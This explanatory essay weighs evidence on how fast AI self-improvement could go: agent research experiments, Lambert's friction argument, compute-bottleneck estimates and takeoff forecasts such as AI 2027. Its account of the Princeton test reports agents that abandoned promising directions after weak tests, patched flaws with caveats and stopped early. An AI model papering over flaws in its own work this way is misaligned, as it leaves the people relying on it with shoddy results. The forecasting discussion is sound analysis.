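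Small-scale success can also mislead by failing to carry over to larger models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent over a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 of compute. Their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

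Mathematics gives better evidence that AI can have deep new ideas. Ramez Naam notes in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (2026) that in 2026 AI produced a proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AI also helped to settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. These results make it hard to argue that AI can only refine existing ideas. But people had already stated those problems exactly, and a proof can be checked without building anything. Someone looking for a new paradigm has to decide what to look for, and may need a large training run to test an idea.

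### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) makes the best-known argument that AI self-improvement will stay gradual, in *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI is becoming central to AI research, but argues that runaway self-improvement requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met, so that progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential.

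One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a loss, but a useful model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert thinks the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. He says over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas, so each added copy contributes less than the last. People struggle to direct many agents at once. A researcher can usefully run three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 good tasks a day. OpenAI's figures fit this so far. By mid-October, over two-thirds of its researchers had run at least four agents at once, but only a little over 10 percent had run 16.

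Lambert's last point is that people decide who gets the compute, and companies won't let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it as they like. He considers this a smaller obstacle than the others. It is also the easiest to remove, since a company can change its mind.

A test from 2026 supports his claim about narrowness. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based team asked agents to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and compute. The papers' original authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and they stopped with more than half of their AI budget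 unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

The strongest reply to Lambert is METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has doubled anyway. If friction were as strong as he expects, it should have shown up by now. METR also looked for limits from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic removed the details.

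Anthropic adds that research may not need much brilliance. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, and most of the progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. This is a good reason to expect faster progress within the present paradigm, but a new paradigm might depend on the kind of judgment agents still lack.

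A doubling of the pace is consistent with Lambert's view, since he expected a big step in 2026 and warned that the start of an S-curve feels like an exponential. A second doubling over the next year or so would be hard to reconcile with his view, particularly at laboratories whose compute hasn't started growing faster.

### Experiments on the compute bottleneck

The most directly testable part of this dispute is whether AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. If a group with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, many AI researchers could make progress on a fixed number of chips. They also suggested testing how often methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies can afford to run that test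 at full scale.

No laboratory seems to have published a randomised test of this kind. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new training text addresses another of Ho and Whitfill's questions, how much progress comes from data, but it doesn't measure how much compute researchers need.

An OpenAI survey gives a rough indication. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30 percent of the team's compute or 40 percent of its people. Suppose research output is K^s × L^(1−s), where K is compute, L is labour and s is the weight on compute. If the two sacrifices are equally bad, then

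0.7^s = 0.6^(1−s)

which gives s ≈ 0.59. This is at the low end of the 0.59 to 0.75 that Ho and Whitfill had guessed from how companies spend their research money.

With that weight, a software explosion on fixed chips would need λ/β above about 2.4 instead of 1. That is slightly more than the 2.1 implied by Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress. The same answers suggest that agents raise a team's output by only about 23 percent, far less than the staff polls at Anthropic imply. All of this rests on quick answers to a hypothetical question, and the formula assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree, which is what an experiment should test.

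OpenAI also had an accidental experiment in August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra models. Compute allocated to training those models with reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent within a week, but OpenAI found that work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. This suggests that compute was already scarce and many other experiments were waiting for it, though it doesn't show how useful those experiments were.

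### How fast do forecasters expect takeoff to be?

Many current forecasts are about when AI will take over AI research, which is separate from how fast progress would be afterwards. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

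The best-known forecast of what happens next is *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In that scenario, AI goes from coding better than any human to superintelligence in about nine months. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human are each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough compute for all their experiments. Even with this severe bottleneck, the takeoff is fast. The forecast depends on AI acquiring research judgment soon after it masters coding, and on many years' worth of algorithmic progress remaining to be found.

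Mowshowitz thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Some well-informed people had expected much less. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued for a slower takeoff in reply to Byrnes, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion, because the tasks that AI can reliably finish inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the AI Futures Project forecast. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, with superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But he doubts this will lead to a general explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

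If Naam's measure of strength works like k, his estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a k of about 0.56. Both are below the threshold of 1, but they imply very different amounts of warning. A loop at 0.56 would have to become about 1.8 times stronger to reach the threshold, while a loop at 0.1 would have to become 10 times stronger.
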